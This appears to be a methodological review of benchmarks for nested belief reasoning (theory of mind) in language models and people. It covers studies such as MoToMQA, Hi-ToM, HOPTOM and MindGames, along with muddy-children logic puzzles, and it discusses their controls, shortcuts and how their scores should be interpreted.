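In one of the new stories, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush, and the wind blows it under the car without her noticing. People then come and go while the drawing's location, or the plan for it, keeps changing. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

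| Part of the chain followed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran | Study |
| Dad, Gran | Kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | Under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | Behind the bush |
| Peter | Bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | Living room |
| Peter, Mary, Mum | Little box |
| Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad | Little box |
| All five | Little box |

Each wrong answer corresponds to one way of stopping before the end of the chain. Two partial chains still lead to the right answer, so the story can overstate how many levels a respondent can follow, but far less than the older stories do.

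Accuracy fell from 80% on the older stories to 17% on the new ones, where random guessing would give 14%. A $4 bonus for getting everything right made no reliable difference. The second study used only the new stories, with minor corrections, and 30 people without special help scored 15%. Another 30 scored 45%. Wilson and colleagues offered this group £10 for a perfect score, advised them to take their time and use pen and paper, gave them a practice story, and led up to each question with easier ones, starting with what the last person in the chain thinks. Because the group received all of these measures together, it is unclear which ones helped.

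The choice of story made a large difference. With all this help, 19 of the 30 correctly answered the five-layer question about the drawing, but only 8 of the same 30 did so for a story about trainee chefs, which was about 50% longer. Many adults also failed second-order questions, although many children of five or six pass second-order tasks with simpler plots. Wilson and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of characters, places and moves that a valid five-layer question requires. The new stories may therefore underestimate how many layers people can follow when the plot is simple.

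The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim about four or five levels, that some adults can answer five-layer questions when given time, money and guidance. There is no good evidence that most adults do so routinely. It is also unclear where adults start to fail without help, because Wilson and colleagues gave the unaided groups only five-layer questions. Even in the group with help, orders 1 and 2 were the only ones at which a majority answered correctly on both stories. A tester who wants to compare a model with people should therefore give people the same questions under the same conditions, rather than rely on a limit taken from the literature.

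### MoToMQA

Street and colleagues collected a large amount of their own human data. Their test, MoToMQA, follows the format of the 1998 test. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters and twenty statements. Ten statements concern mental states, with one true and one false at each level from 2 to 6. The other ten are factual controls containing two to six facts. The audit by You and colleagues found only three or four nested layers in the level 6 statements.

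The human sample consisted of 29,259 people in the UK, aged 18 to 65, with English as a first language. Each read one story and judged one statement, either from memory or with the story still on the screen. About 200 people judged each statement.

The five models were LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-4 from OpenAI. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with additional training in following instructions. Street and colleagues ran them between February 2023 and January 2024. They gave each model every statement four times, using two versions of the prompt, each once with "true" mentioned first and once with "false" first. They counted whichever word the model gave the higher probability as its answer, after adding together the probabilities for different capitalizations, so the model could not reason in writing. They left out Google's Gemini because its interface did not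 provide these probabilities.

| Percentage correct | LaMDA | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 50 | 64 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Level 3 | 50 | 55 | 95 | 52 | 95 | 93 |
| Level 4 | 50 | 59 | 79 | 57 | 73 | 82 |
| Level 5 | 50 | 61 | 77 | 59 | 82 | 98 |
| Level 6 | 50 | 57 | 71 | 41 | 93 | 82 |
| All mental statements | 50 | 59 | 84 | 52 | 89 | 90 |
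| All factual statements | 50 | 60 | 94 | 63 | 94 | 98 |

(LaMDA answered "true" to everything, which is right half the time. The 55% that the paper lists for it at level 6 must be a misprint.)

These models are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that attracted attention was that GPT-4 outscored adults at level 6, by 93% to 82%. That is 52 correct answers out of 56 against 46, and the difference is not statistically significant by Street and colleagues' own test. Adults outscored GPT-4 at level 5, and that difference is significant. The 56 answers at level 6 also come from only fourteen statements, each tested in four conditions, so two statements could account for GPT-4's whole lead.

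Street and colleagues also calculated the human percentages from the majority vote on each statement in each condition, to match the single answer they had from each model. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the human score would have been 100%, so a typical adult may have done considerably worse than 90%.

The scores also don't show the sharp cut-off that a depth bound predicts. People did worse at level 4 than at level 5, and GPT-4 did worse at level 4 than at level 6. Street and colleagues suggest that a different cognitive process may take over in people at level 5, and that GPT-4 may have picked up the pattern from human writing. A few awkward statements at level 4 seem a likelier cause, since each level has only fourteen, although the researchers found nothing unusual about those statements when they checked.

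The factual controls were more useful. GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM got 94% of them right, so they had little trouble with the stories themselves. GPT-3.5 got only 63% right, so its failures on the mental statements are weak evidence about nesting. The gap between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, though, because the controls require only recall and the mental statements also require inference. The order of the two answers in the question also affected PaLM, which called 73% of all statements true when "true" came first and 47% when "false" did. GPT-4 and the human participants showed no such effect.

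### What writing by hand gains and loses

Handwritten stories can cover situations that program-generated stories about moving balls between boxes cannot. The MoToMQA stories deal with infidelity, death and rivalry at work, and a respondent may have to interpret a raised eyebrow. The statements about these stories are less natural. Van Duijn reports that a corpus of ten million words of spoken Dutch contains no sentence with four or more nested clauses about mental states. People convey something that complicated by telling a story in several sentences. A respondent may therefore understand the situation but fail to follow the statement about it.

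The writers of these stories keep no log of who saw what, so nobody can compute the right answer, and people have to use judgement to settle disputes like the one about Henry. Sometimes the text contains the answer. In one of O'Grady and colleagues' stories, Amy assures Tim that Sheila means to keep John from knowing that she has noticed his crush on her. The order-5 question is whether Amy knows that Sheila intends John to think she hasn't noticed, so a respondent only has to recognize the paraphrase.

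Street and colleagues acknowledge that 140 statements is few for a language model test, and that they did not control whether a statement was about thinking or feeling. They wrote new stories so that the models could not have seen them in training, but they have since published the stories, so later models may well have seen them. Writing replacements takes a lot of work. Wilson and colleagues wrote only two stories for their experiments, and they could not remove the two remaining shortcuts without making the stories far too long and complicated.

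## Generated stories with checked depth

A program can produce hundreds of stories by starting with the events and adding the wording last. The tester decides who sees each event and who knows that they saw it. The program then works out what each character believes, and the tester keeps only the questions that require the whole chain of beliefs.

### From the event log to the prose

For each event, the log records where the object ends up, who learns this, and who knows that they learned it. You et al. group people who see the event and see each other see it, and link groups with one-way arrows. For example, {Ann, Ben} → Carol means that Ann and Ben secretly watch Carol find something out. A separate mark identifies people who the others wrongly think noticed the event, such as someone who was in the room but looking at a phone.

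Take a story about a set of keys.

| Event | What happens | Who sees it | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann hangs up the keys in front of Ben and Carol | {Ann, Ben, Carol} | Hook |
| 2 | Carol has gone out, and Ann and Ben move the keys | {Ann, Ben} | Bowl |
| 3 | Ben moves the keys, and Ann watches him in a mirror without his noticing | Ann → Ben | Drawer |
| 4 | Ben has gone out too, and Ann takes the keys | {Ann} | Bag |

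The program should then list possible belief chains and compute the answer to each one, which is where the keys were after the latest event that supports the whole chain. It should also compute the answers for chains with some names missing.

| Where does … the keys are? | Answer | Effective order | Shallower question with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben think Ann thinks | Bowl | 2 | None |
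| Ann think Ben thinks | Drawer | 2 | What does Ben think? |
| Carol think Ann thinks | Hook | 1 | What does Carol think? |
| Ben think Ann thinks Carol thinks | Hook | 3 | What does Carol think? |
| Ann think Ben thinks Ann thinks | Bowl | 3 | What does Ben think Ann thinks? |

The best question here is "Where does Ben think Ann thinks the keys are?" The keys started on the hook, Ben thinks they are in the drawer, and Ann knows they are in her bag, so only someone who considers Ben's view of Ann will answer "the bowl". The question about Carol and Ann has an effective order of 1, so it can serve as a control.

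One more secret makes the last question in the table just as good a test. Suppose Ben notices Ann in the mirror and says nothing. He now thinks Ann thinks the keys are in the drawer. Ann doesn't know he noticed her, so she still thinks he thinks she would look in the bowl. The answer to the third-order question is still "the bowl", but a respondent who leaves out any of the names will now say "the drawer" or "the bag". Deeper questions need more secrets like this, and the story soon becomes rather contrived.

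Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated much of this procedure for questions up to second order. In their program, ExploreToM, each action is a function that takes the current state of the world and everyone's beliefs and returns the new ones. Any action can have a secret witness or a person who is present but distracted. In earlier generators, all witnesses to an event knew about each other. The program takes the answers from the beliefs it tracks, so labelling does not use a language model. It also looks for questions whose answer would change if they named a different person. This filter is sensible but weak, because very few of ExploreToM's second-order location questions have full effective order.

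Sclar and colleagues also search for the stories that are hardest for a particular model. On one set, GPT-4o answered 9% of the first-order questions correctly. The search is good for finding weaknesses, but because it selects for stories the model fails on, the resulting score doesn't estimate how many levels the model can follow.

The last step is to turn the list of events into prose. In ExploreToM, a language model rewrites the events one at a time, which keeps them in order, and after each step a language model checks that everyone's beliefs still match the log. Sclar and colleagues consider the bare list of events more reliable and use it for testing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) also skips the rewriting, but because models reportedly do better on the polished version. A tester who wants natural prose should therefore also test models on the bare list.

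StorySim, the generator in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), fixes the key events in a storyboard, then fills in the rest of the story. A tester could use the filler to make stories equally long at every depth, so that a model that struggles with long stories doesn't appear to struggle with deep nesting.

Before using the questions, the tester should try to answer them with simple rules. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, show a language model a sample of questions with their answers and ask it to suggest rules that might predict the answers. They turn each rule into a few lines of code, run it on other questions, and flag it if it beats guessing by at least 20 percentage points. In ExploreToM, two rules together gave the right answer 87% of the time: name the only or most prominent room if the question asks for a room, and otherwise name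 the last container mentioned.

### Hi-ToM

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *HI-TOM*, which they believed was the first benchmark for language models with third- and fourth-order questions. In each story, five people enter a room where an object is in a container. One after another, they move the object or leave it alone, then go out. A story has one to three such rounds. After a round, some people may make false claims about where the object is, either publicly or to one other person. A listener believes the claim if the speaker left the room after the listener did. Few readers would guess this rule, so the prompt states it along with several other assumptions.

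He and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models. Their main measure, joint accuracy, fell from nearly perfect for plain questions about the object's location to nearly zero at fourth order. Joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly, so it can never rise with order. Even if a model had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever its depth, its joint accuracy would fall from 60% to 8%. But ordinary accuracy also declined. About 60% of GPT-4's fourth-order answers repeated its first-order answer for the same story, although only 22% of the correct answers did. Hi-ToM's first-order question is about the last person in the chain, so GPT-4 was often just reporting what that person thought.

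Newer models do much better. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to reason step by step, and the models answered between 59% and 85% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

These scores are poor evidence of nested reasoning, even apart from the low effective order of most questions. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, gives a simple formula for the stories without false claims: the answer is where the object was after the last event that everyone in the chain saw. The order of the names doesn't affect the answer, so a list of who saw what is enough to find it. The formula works because people in the same room always see each other. In the story about the keys, Ann's glimpse in the mirror breaks this symmetry, so the answer changes from "the bowl" to "the drawer" when Ann and Ben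 swap places in the question.

Zhong and colleagues found an even simpler rule for Hi-ToM, which is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left. They report that this rule answers 99% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly. That is hard to reconcile with the audit by You and colleagues, who found that shallower answers of any kind were right for only 85% of fourth-order questions. The contradictions among Hi-ToM's official answers may explain the difference.

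### How HOPTOM works

HOPTOM (You et al., October 2026) is designed to avoid these problems. It starts from ten prototypes, each a fixed pattern of who learns what and who knows about it. The prototypes involve secret watchers, people who are present but not paying attention, lies, honest mistakes, and news that arrives late. Some questions return to an earlier person, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks.

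Each prototype has ten variants with different names, settings, objects and wording but the same pattern. Every variant comes as a narrative and as a dialogue with stage directions, which makes 200 texts. Each text has five certified questions, one at each nominal order from 1 to 5, and four controls, one at each order from 2 to 5. This gives 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. A certified question has full effective order, and You and colleagues checked each one by hand against the events behind its prefixes. Respondents write their own answers, because a list of options can change the scores considerably.

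The controls are about the same stories and have just as many layers in their wording, but a respondent can answer them with less.

| Kind of control | Number in the 100 narratives | Why it is easier | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumed perspectives | 120 | Some people in the chain learned of the same event together | Trouble with long nested wording |
| Idle gaps | 130 | People missed different things, but nothing that affects the answer | Trouble telling which absences matter |
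| Both | 100 | Both of the above | Trouble with the wording and with absences together |
| Coinciding answers | 50 | Each layer has its own event, but a shallower answer is also right | A habit of answering a shallower question |

If a model fails the certified fourth-order questions but correctly answers the controls with subsumed perspectives, it can evidently read a sentence with four names, so its problem is probably keeping the perspectives apart. If it does well only when the answers coincide, it is probably answering a shallower question. The published scores combine all four kinds of question, so they don't show which problem a model has.

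The controls also become more demanding as nominal order rises, with a mean effective order of 1.2 at nominal order 2, 1.8 at order 3, 2.7 at order 4 and 3.1 at order 5. On average, a fifth-order control therefore depends on more events than a certified second-order question.

### How the models did

You and colleagues tested four models in September 2026. The models answered without extended thinking, and their scores are much higher with it. The table gives the percentage of certified questions each model answered correctly, with 200 questions at each order.

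| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Accuracy falls with order, but three of the models miss more than a quarter of even the first-order questions, which involve no nesting. When the same models reason step by step, they average 90% on the first-order questions about the narratives, so the stories do contain the answers. Much of the difficulty without step-by-step reasoning seems to come from following the plot.

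The means also lack the single sharp drop that a depth bound predicts. They fall between first and second order, barely change between second and third, and fall again between third and fourth. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because all 200 questions at each order come from only ten prototypes. One prototype with an unusually easy third-order question can raise the score at that order by up to ten points.

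The difference between the certified questions and the controls is less dramatic than the fall from 73.5% to 20.0%. At fourth order, GPT-6 Sol did better on the controls than on the certified questions, while the other three models did badly on both. Over orders 2 to 5 combined, GPT-6 Sol answered about 47% of the certified questions and 55.5% of the controls correctly. The other models scored 4 to 11 points higher on the controls. These comparisons are approximate because the control figures cover only the narratives. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on the controls at orders 2 to 4.

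Some of the errors on certified questions therefore come from the extra perspectives, but a model that fails the controls nearly as often has other problems too. Those problems also affect its fourth-order score, so the score doesn't measure only how well it handles four layers.

### Twenty people answering from memory

You and colleagues also gave three of the stories to 20 people from a Chinese online survey panel. The participants read a story, answered its five certified questions and then its four controls, and went on to the next. They could not reread a story while answering. Each percentage in the table is based on 60 answers.

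| Percentage correct | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified questions | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Controls | – | 76.7 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 11.7 |

At fourth order, people gave 4 correct answers out of 60 on the certified questions and 25 out of 60 on the controls. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this gap, because the controls always came later, when people would have remembered less of the story, but practice might explain part of it. The result fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that people do far worse when a partial chain no longer leads to the right answer.

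The pilot is a weak baseline for the models. Its participants had to remember the stories, while the models had the whole text available. The participants gave wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions about what a single person thinks. They took 24 minutes on average to read three stories and answer 27 questions, which is less than a minute per question. They were paid for completing the questionnaire, with no mention of a bonus for correct answers. Wilson and colleagues' participants did much better with a bonus and other help.

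Each order also has only three certified questions, one per story, which is probably why people did so much better at third order than at second. GPT-6 Sol scored 32.5% at fourth order and the participants scored 6.7%, but this doesn't show that it follows nested beliefs better than people do. A fair comparison would let people keep the text, pay them for correct answers, and use all ten prototypes.

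### Problems that remain

Certification doesn't rule out shortcuts. In a later analysis, You and colleagues separated certified questions with a shortcut from those without one. They counted a question as having a shortcut if the right answer was also the object's real location, what the first or last person in the chain believed, or the answer to a shorter prefix. Above first order, Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 64% of the questions with a shortcut, and Qwen3-32B answered 56%. Both scored 10% on the questions without one. The certified scores for the four larger models mix the two kinds, so they may overstate how often those models follow the whole chain. Testers using HOPTOM should report results on questions without shortcuts separately.

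The use of only ten prototypes also limits the stories' future use. There are 3,600 questions in Chinese and English combined, but a model trained on them could learn the ten patterns and recognize them under new names. New prototypes would help, but more variants of the same ones wouldn't.

In every certified question, the events run backward in time from the first name in the chain to the last, as they do in the story about the keys. The answer to the deepest question is therefore one of the object's first locations, and a model that just names an early location may be right. You et al. suggest this is one reason GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. The researchers put other events in between to make the pattern less regular, but that doesn't remove it.

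The paper describes the backward order as part of HOPTOM's design, but its definition leaves little room to follow its advice to vary the timing. Under its rule, any event that supports [Ann, Ben, Carol] also supports [Ann, Ben], so the latest event for the longer chain can't come after the latest event for the shorter one. The only exception is when the shorter chain contains just the first name. If Ann knows where the keys are and overhears someone telling Ben a lie about them, her view of Ben's belief changes but her own belief doesn't.

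Lies could also break the pattern further along the chain. If Ann watches Ben lie to Carol, and knows that Ben is lying, she learns what Ben thinks Carol thinks but nothing new about what Ben himself thinks. The rule cannot count this event for the longer chain only. To include such cases, a tester would have to compute the beliefs another way, such as with a possible-worlds model.

An easier remedy is to move the object several times before the event that settles the deepest layer, so that the answer is no longer one of the first places mentioned. The tester can then check how often the rule "name the first location" gives the right answer. Sulc did this with newly generated stories in which the first location was the answer to only 10% to 28% of the questions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses a related check for simpler stories, randomizing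 the order of the clauses and reporting accuracy separately for each order. A model that only repeats the last colour mentioned then shows a large gap in accuracy between the two orders. The equivalent for HOPTOM would be to report accuracy separately for answers that appear early, in the middle and late in the story.

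## Logic puzzles labelled by a solver

Characters in a story about a moving ball learn from what they see, but those in the muddy children puzzle also learn from each other's answers. Whether Alice can tell that she is muddy therefore depends on what Bob could have worked out. A program called a solver can find the right answer by ruling out possible worlds, so a tester can label thousands of these puzzles without a human judge. Unfortunately, many of them can also be solved with a short arithmetic calculation.

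### How a solver labels a puzzle

Van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe a solver called SMCDEL. Its input has three parts:

- the basic facts, such as p_1, p_2 and p_3 for "child 1 is muddy" and so on
- a law that every world must obey, which at first allows everything
- the facts that each agent can observe (child 1 observes p_2 and p_3)

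Two worlds look the same to an agent if they agree on everything that agent observes. An announcement adds a condition to the law. "At least one of you is muddy" adds p_1 ∨ p_2 ∨ p_3, where ∨ means "or". If all three children then say they don't know their own state, the solver works out that this is equivalent to

(p_1 ∨ p_2) ∧ (p_1 ∨ p_3) ∧ (p_2 ∨ p_3),

which means that at least two children are muddy. It has turned a statement about knowledge into a statement about mud.

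Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, use a simpler solver that lists the worlds one by one:

1. List every world that fits the announcement.
2. For each agent, collect the listed worlds that match what the agent actually sees. If the agent's own status is the same in all of them, the agent knows it.
3. Repeat step 2 for every other listed world, as if it were the actual one, to find out who would know there.
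4. Delete each world in which the set of agents who know would differ from the actual set.
5. Go on to the next round with the remaining worlds. Stop when only one is left or a round deletes nothing.

The nesting comes from steps 3 and 4. The worlds deleted in one round determine who knows in the next, so an answer in round 3 can depend on what one agent concluded from another's answer in round 1.

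With n agents there can be 2^n worlds, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. Comparing every world with every other takes up to about n² · 4^n comparisons per round, or n² · 2^n operations if the program first groups the worlds by what each agent sees. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, explain that checking a statement after public announcements takes only polynomial time in the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially. SMCDEL stores the law as a compact diagram instead of listing the worlds, which is much faster in practice, though either method is adequate for ten agents. Checking is still hard in the worst case, since Behnke and colleagues prove that checking a statement against such a diagram is PSPACE-complete even without announcements.

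### MindGames

Sileo and Lernould (2023) say that *MindGames* was the first paper to test language models on epistemic logic problems written in English. The problems involve two or three people and use four set-ups.

| Set-up | What each person can see at the start |
|---|---|
| Muddy foreheads | Everyone's forehead except their own |
| Muddy foreheads and a mirror | Everyone's forehead |
| Thirst | Only whether they themselves are thirsty |
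| Red and black cards | A random selection of the cards |

Each problem begins with a public announcement, for instance that someone's forehead is muddy. A few more announcements may follow, many of them about what somebody doesn't know. The model then judges a statement of nominal order 1 or 2, such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy". Sileo and Lernould wrote "can know" because a real Alice might miss the inference. The solver SMCDEL labelled the statements as true or false. The final test had 400 problems per set-up, and the statement was true in half of them.

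Two researchers in language processing judged 50 problems from each set-up and averaged 94%. Most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". The language models did far worse. In the Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), larger models did better only when the prompt included five solved examples. The GPT-3 family showed no clear improvement with size. In May 2023, Sileo and Lernould also tested newer models on 20 problems. GPT-3.5 got 12 right and GPT-4 got 14, compared with 10 expected from guessing.

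One of GPT-4's published mistakes has little to do with nesting. After an announcement that not everyone's forehead is muddy, it denied that Robert could know whether everyone's forehead is muddy, even though he had just learned this from the announcement.

Sileo and Lernould also looked for shortcuts. They trained a small model, with 44 million parameters in its main part, on 11,200 problems, and it judged 83% of new ones correctly. They assumed that the problems it answered correctly with high confidence contained shortcuts, and published its confidence so that others could remove those problems. They kept these problems in their own experiments because the language models were already failing the easy ones.

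MindGames only uses statements up to order 2, so it could not measure a high ceiling, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. But Sileo and Lernould also pointed out that most people would hesitate to say a solver has theory of mind, even though it gets all the problems right. This point applies to every test in this family.

### Counting muddy children

Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy and Charlie is clean. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) traces this case through its rounds, as the number of possible worlds falls from 8 to 7, then to 4, and finally to 1. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2011), in *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, solve the same case by tracking only how many children might be muddy.

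| Stage | Worlds left | Possible totals | Who now knows their own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Nobody |
| After "at least one of you is muddy" | All but ccc | 1, 2, 3 | Nobody |
| After all three say "I don't know" | mmm, mmc, mcm, cmm | 2, 3 | Alice and Bob |
| After Alice and Bob say they know | mmc | 2 | All three |

Alice at first considers mmc and cmc possible, which differ only in her own forehead. In cmc, Bob would see two clean faces and know that he was muddy. He says he doesn't know, so Alice rules out cmc and knows that she is muddy. Charlie at first considers mmc and mmm possible. In mmm, Alice would see two muddy faces and still be unsure in round 2, so Charlie rules out mmm when she says she knows.

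Alice sees one muddy child, so she knows the total is 1 or 2. When everyone answers "I don't know" in round 1, she can rule out 1, so she must be the second muddy child. Charlie sees two muddy children, so for him the total is 2 or 3. If it were 3, nobody would know in round 2. Alice and Bob do know, so the total is 2 and Charlie is clean.

Counting works because each child sees everyone else. It doesn't matter which child is which, because all the muddy children are in the same position and so are all the clean ones. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik represent the puzzle with only 2n + 1 states: n + 1 for the possible totals and n for the possible counts of muddy faces a child might see. For ten children, that is 21 states instead of 1,024 worlds. SMCDEL has a module for this version too, *SMCDEL.Other.MCTRIANGLE*.

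They also show that the number of rounds equals the distance from the actual total to the nearest total that the announcement excludes. If the father says "an even number of you are muddy", both neighbouring totals are excluded, and everyone can answer in round 1 by counting faces. If he says "at least q", the nearest excluded total is q − 1. For k muddy children, the first to know therefore do so in round

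s = |k − q| + 1,

which is the form that Gabay and colleagues use. The muddy children know in round s and the clean ones in round s + 1. (The absolute value allows for "at most q", where the clean children know first. "At least 0" tells nobody anything.) With k = 2 and q = 1, this gives rounds 2 and 3, as in the table.

A child can use a rule simpler than the formula. If the father says that at least q children are muddy, then after r rounds in which nobody knows, at least q + r are muddy. Suppose there are ten children, the father says that at least three are muddy, and Dan sees six muddy faces. After four rounds of "I don't know", at least seven children must be muddy, so in round 5 Dan says he is muddy. Using the rule takes only addition, although proving it takes reasoning about what others know. Van Ditmarsch gives such a proof by induction for q = 1.

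This makes the standard puzzle a very poor measure of depth, even though, by Arthaud and Rinard's theorem, ten muddy children who are told that at least one of them is muddy need depth 9 to solve it.

### Seven stories and two ways of seeing

Gabay and colleagues built their benchmark to separate familiarity with the story from the difficulty of the reasoning. Three of its stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men in coloured hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. The other four are new, and a search found no earlier puzzles like them. They involve tenants after a safety inspection, patients at a health screening, gymnasts in an Olympic qualifier, and singers hoping to make a list of rising talents.

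The language model plays one of ten agents. A single prompt gives it the rules, a small example, what its agent sees and how every agent answered in earlier rounds. The model is asked whether its agent is marked, and must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Depending on the story, "marked" might mean muddy or through to the final.

In the symmetric puzzles, each agent sees all the others but not itself. In the asymmetric ones, a random table of zeros and ones determines who sees whom. Counting the marked agents is no longer enough to solve these puzzles, because the answer also depends on which agents are marked. There are 100 puzzles of each kind, and each appears in all seven stories, which gives 1,400 prompts.

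The 100 symmetric puzzles cover every useful combination of k and q for ten agents. The answer is "Yes" for 55 of them and "No" for 45. Of the 100 asymmetric puzzles, 60 have the answer "Yes" and 40 have the answer "No". The announced minimum is always 8, and the question always comes in round 3.

Gabay and colleagues ask only about the round in which the model's character first has enough information to know the answer, so "I don't know" is never the correct answer to their questions. Before that round, the correct answer is always "I don't know", and after it, the prompt would include the character's own earlier answer.

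They tested nine models. Five did no better than chance on the symmetric muddy children, with scores between 46% and 52%, so the main analysis leaves them out. The table gives the macro F1 scores of the other four.

| Model | Classic, symmetric | New, symmetric | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
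| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The F1 score for "Yes" is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right and the share of puzzles with the answer "Yes" that it gets right. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for "No". Answering by coin toss would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 on the asymmetric puzzles.

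GPT-5 nano's 0.08 is so far below 0.5 that it must have answered "I don't know" most of the time, unless it was somehow wrong on nearly every puzzle. The higher scores are harder to interpret. A model could get 0.61 by guessing slightly better than chance, or by answering "I don't know" to more than half the puzzles and getting all the rest right. The second case would be much more interesting, because a depth-bounded agent should answer "I don't know" when the reasoning gets too deep for it. A tester should therefore report how often each model gives that answer.

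### Did the models recognize a pattern?

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they call pattern-based reasoning, matching a puzzle to a familiar one and applying the usual solution. That solution fails when the agents see only some of the others. They distinguish this from memorizing particular texts, and the symmetric results support the distinction, since changing muddy children into gymnasts made almost no difference to three of the models and only a small one to GPT-5 nano.

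The symmetric scores don't show which pattern the models used, though, or whether they worked out the counting rule themselves. A model could get all 700 symmetric prompts right even more easily, without counting, by answering "No" whenever the prompt reports that the marked agents already know and "Yes" otherwise. This works because marked agents always know one round before unmarked ones, so the prompt reports that they already know if the model's character is unmarked. If the character is marked, the prompt can't report this, because the question comes in the first round in which the marked agents know.

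The fall on the asymmetric puzzles has several possible explanations besides a lack of what Gabay and colleagues call epistemic reasoning. One is that the model has more to keep track of, even with fewer possible worlds. "At least eight of ten" leaves only 56 worlds, while "at least one of ten" leaves 1,023, but the 1,023 reduce to ten totals and the 56 don't. The model must also read a table with 100 entries and remember which agents answered what.

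Newer models also struggle with long deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on true-or-false deductions of increasing length. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a reasoning depth of 16 and declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 fell sharply between 14 and 16, and several other models were close to guessing beyond 10. These figures measure the depth of the deduction, not of nested knowledge. A model could also fail the asymmetric puzzles because the deductions are long, and Gabay and colleagues include no equally laborious puzzles without nesting to rule this out.

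The format of the answers may explain some of the other results. The prompt asks for the answer first and the explanation on a new line, and only the first line counts. A model that doesn't reason privately before it writes therefore has to answer before it can work anything out. This is probably why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% on a puzzle that GPT-5 nano found easy, although Gabay and colleagues don't say whether they had switched on its extended thinking. Its score is poor evidence that it couldn't solve the puzzle. The format matters little to the four models in the table, which do reason privately. It is a much weaker explanation for their lower scores on asymmetric puzzles, because they could reason before answering in both halves of the test.

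The four models in the table date from 2025, so their scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

The stories had an odder effect. GPT-5 did better on the new asymmetric puzzles than on the classic ones, while GPT-5 nano did worse. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic puzzles mislead GPT-5 and help GPT-5 nano. One possible source of confusion is the random table, which stops only the model's own character from seeing itself. Some of the other muddy children can therefore see their own foreheads, which contradicts the puzzle's best-known rule. It is less surprising for a gymnast to have a list of results that includes her own. This explanation is a guess, but a tester could easily check it by stopping every agent from seeing itself.

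### What round 3 says about depth

Gabay and colleagues chose round 3 because they consider it the earliest round that requires nested reasoning about what agents conclude from one another. The example they print is easier than that suggests. At least eight of ten children, numbered 0 to 9, are muddy. The model plays child 0, who sees that 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy and that 9 is clean. In round 1, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 say they know their own state, because they can see their own foreheads. In round 2, children 2 and 3 say they know too. The model has to work out whether child 0 is muddy.

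Child 2 can see 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If all six were muddy, child 2 might be the only clean child and couldn't know its own state, so it must see a clean face. Child 0 can see that 4, 5 and 7 are muddy, so the clean face belongs to 1, 6 or 8. Child 9 is also clean, and at most two children can be clean, so child 0 is muddy.

A complete proof would also check that child 2 couldn't have learned from the round 1 answers that it wasn't the only clean one. This is the nested part, because it requires working out what child 2 could conclude from the other children's answers. A respondent who skips it still gets the right answer. One example doesn't show how often this shortcut works, but a tester could write it in a few lines of code and run it on the other 99 puzzles, as Zhong and colleagues did with their rules for stories.

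Even without shortcuts, the asymmetric puzzles couldn't show how many levels a model can follow, because they all stop at the same round. A model that fails them might be unable to follow the nesting, or it might also fail an equally fiddly puzzle that stops at round 1. If it passes, its limit could still be round 4 or round 8. The symmetric puzzles go up to round 10, and GPT-5 got every one right, but those can be solved by counting alone.

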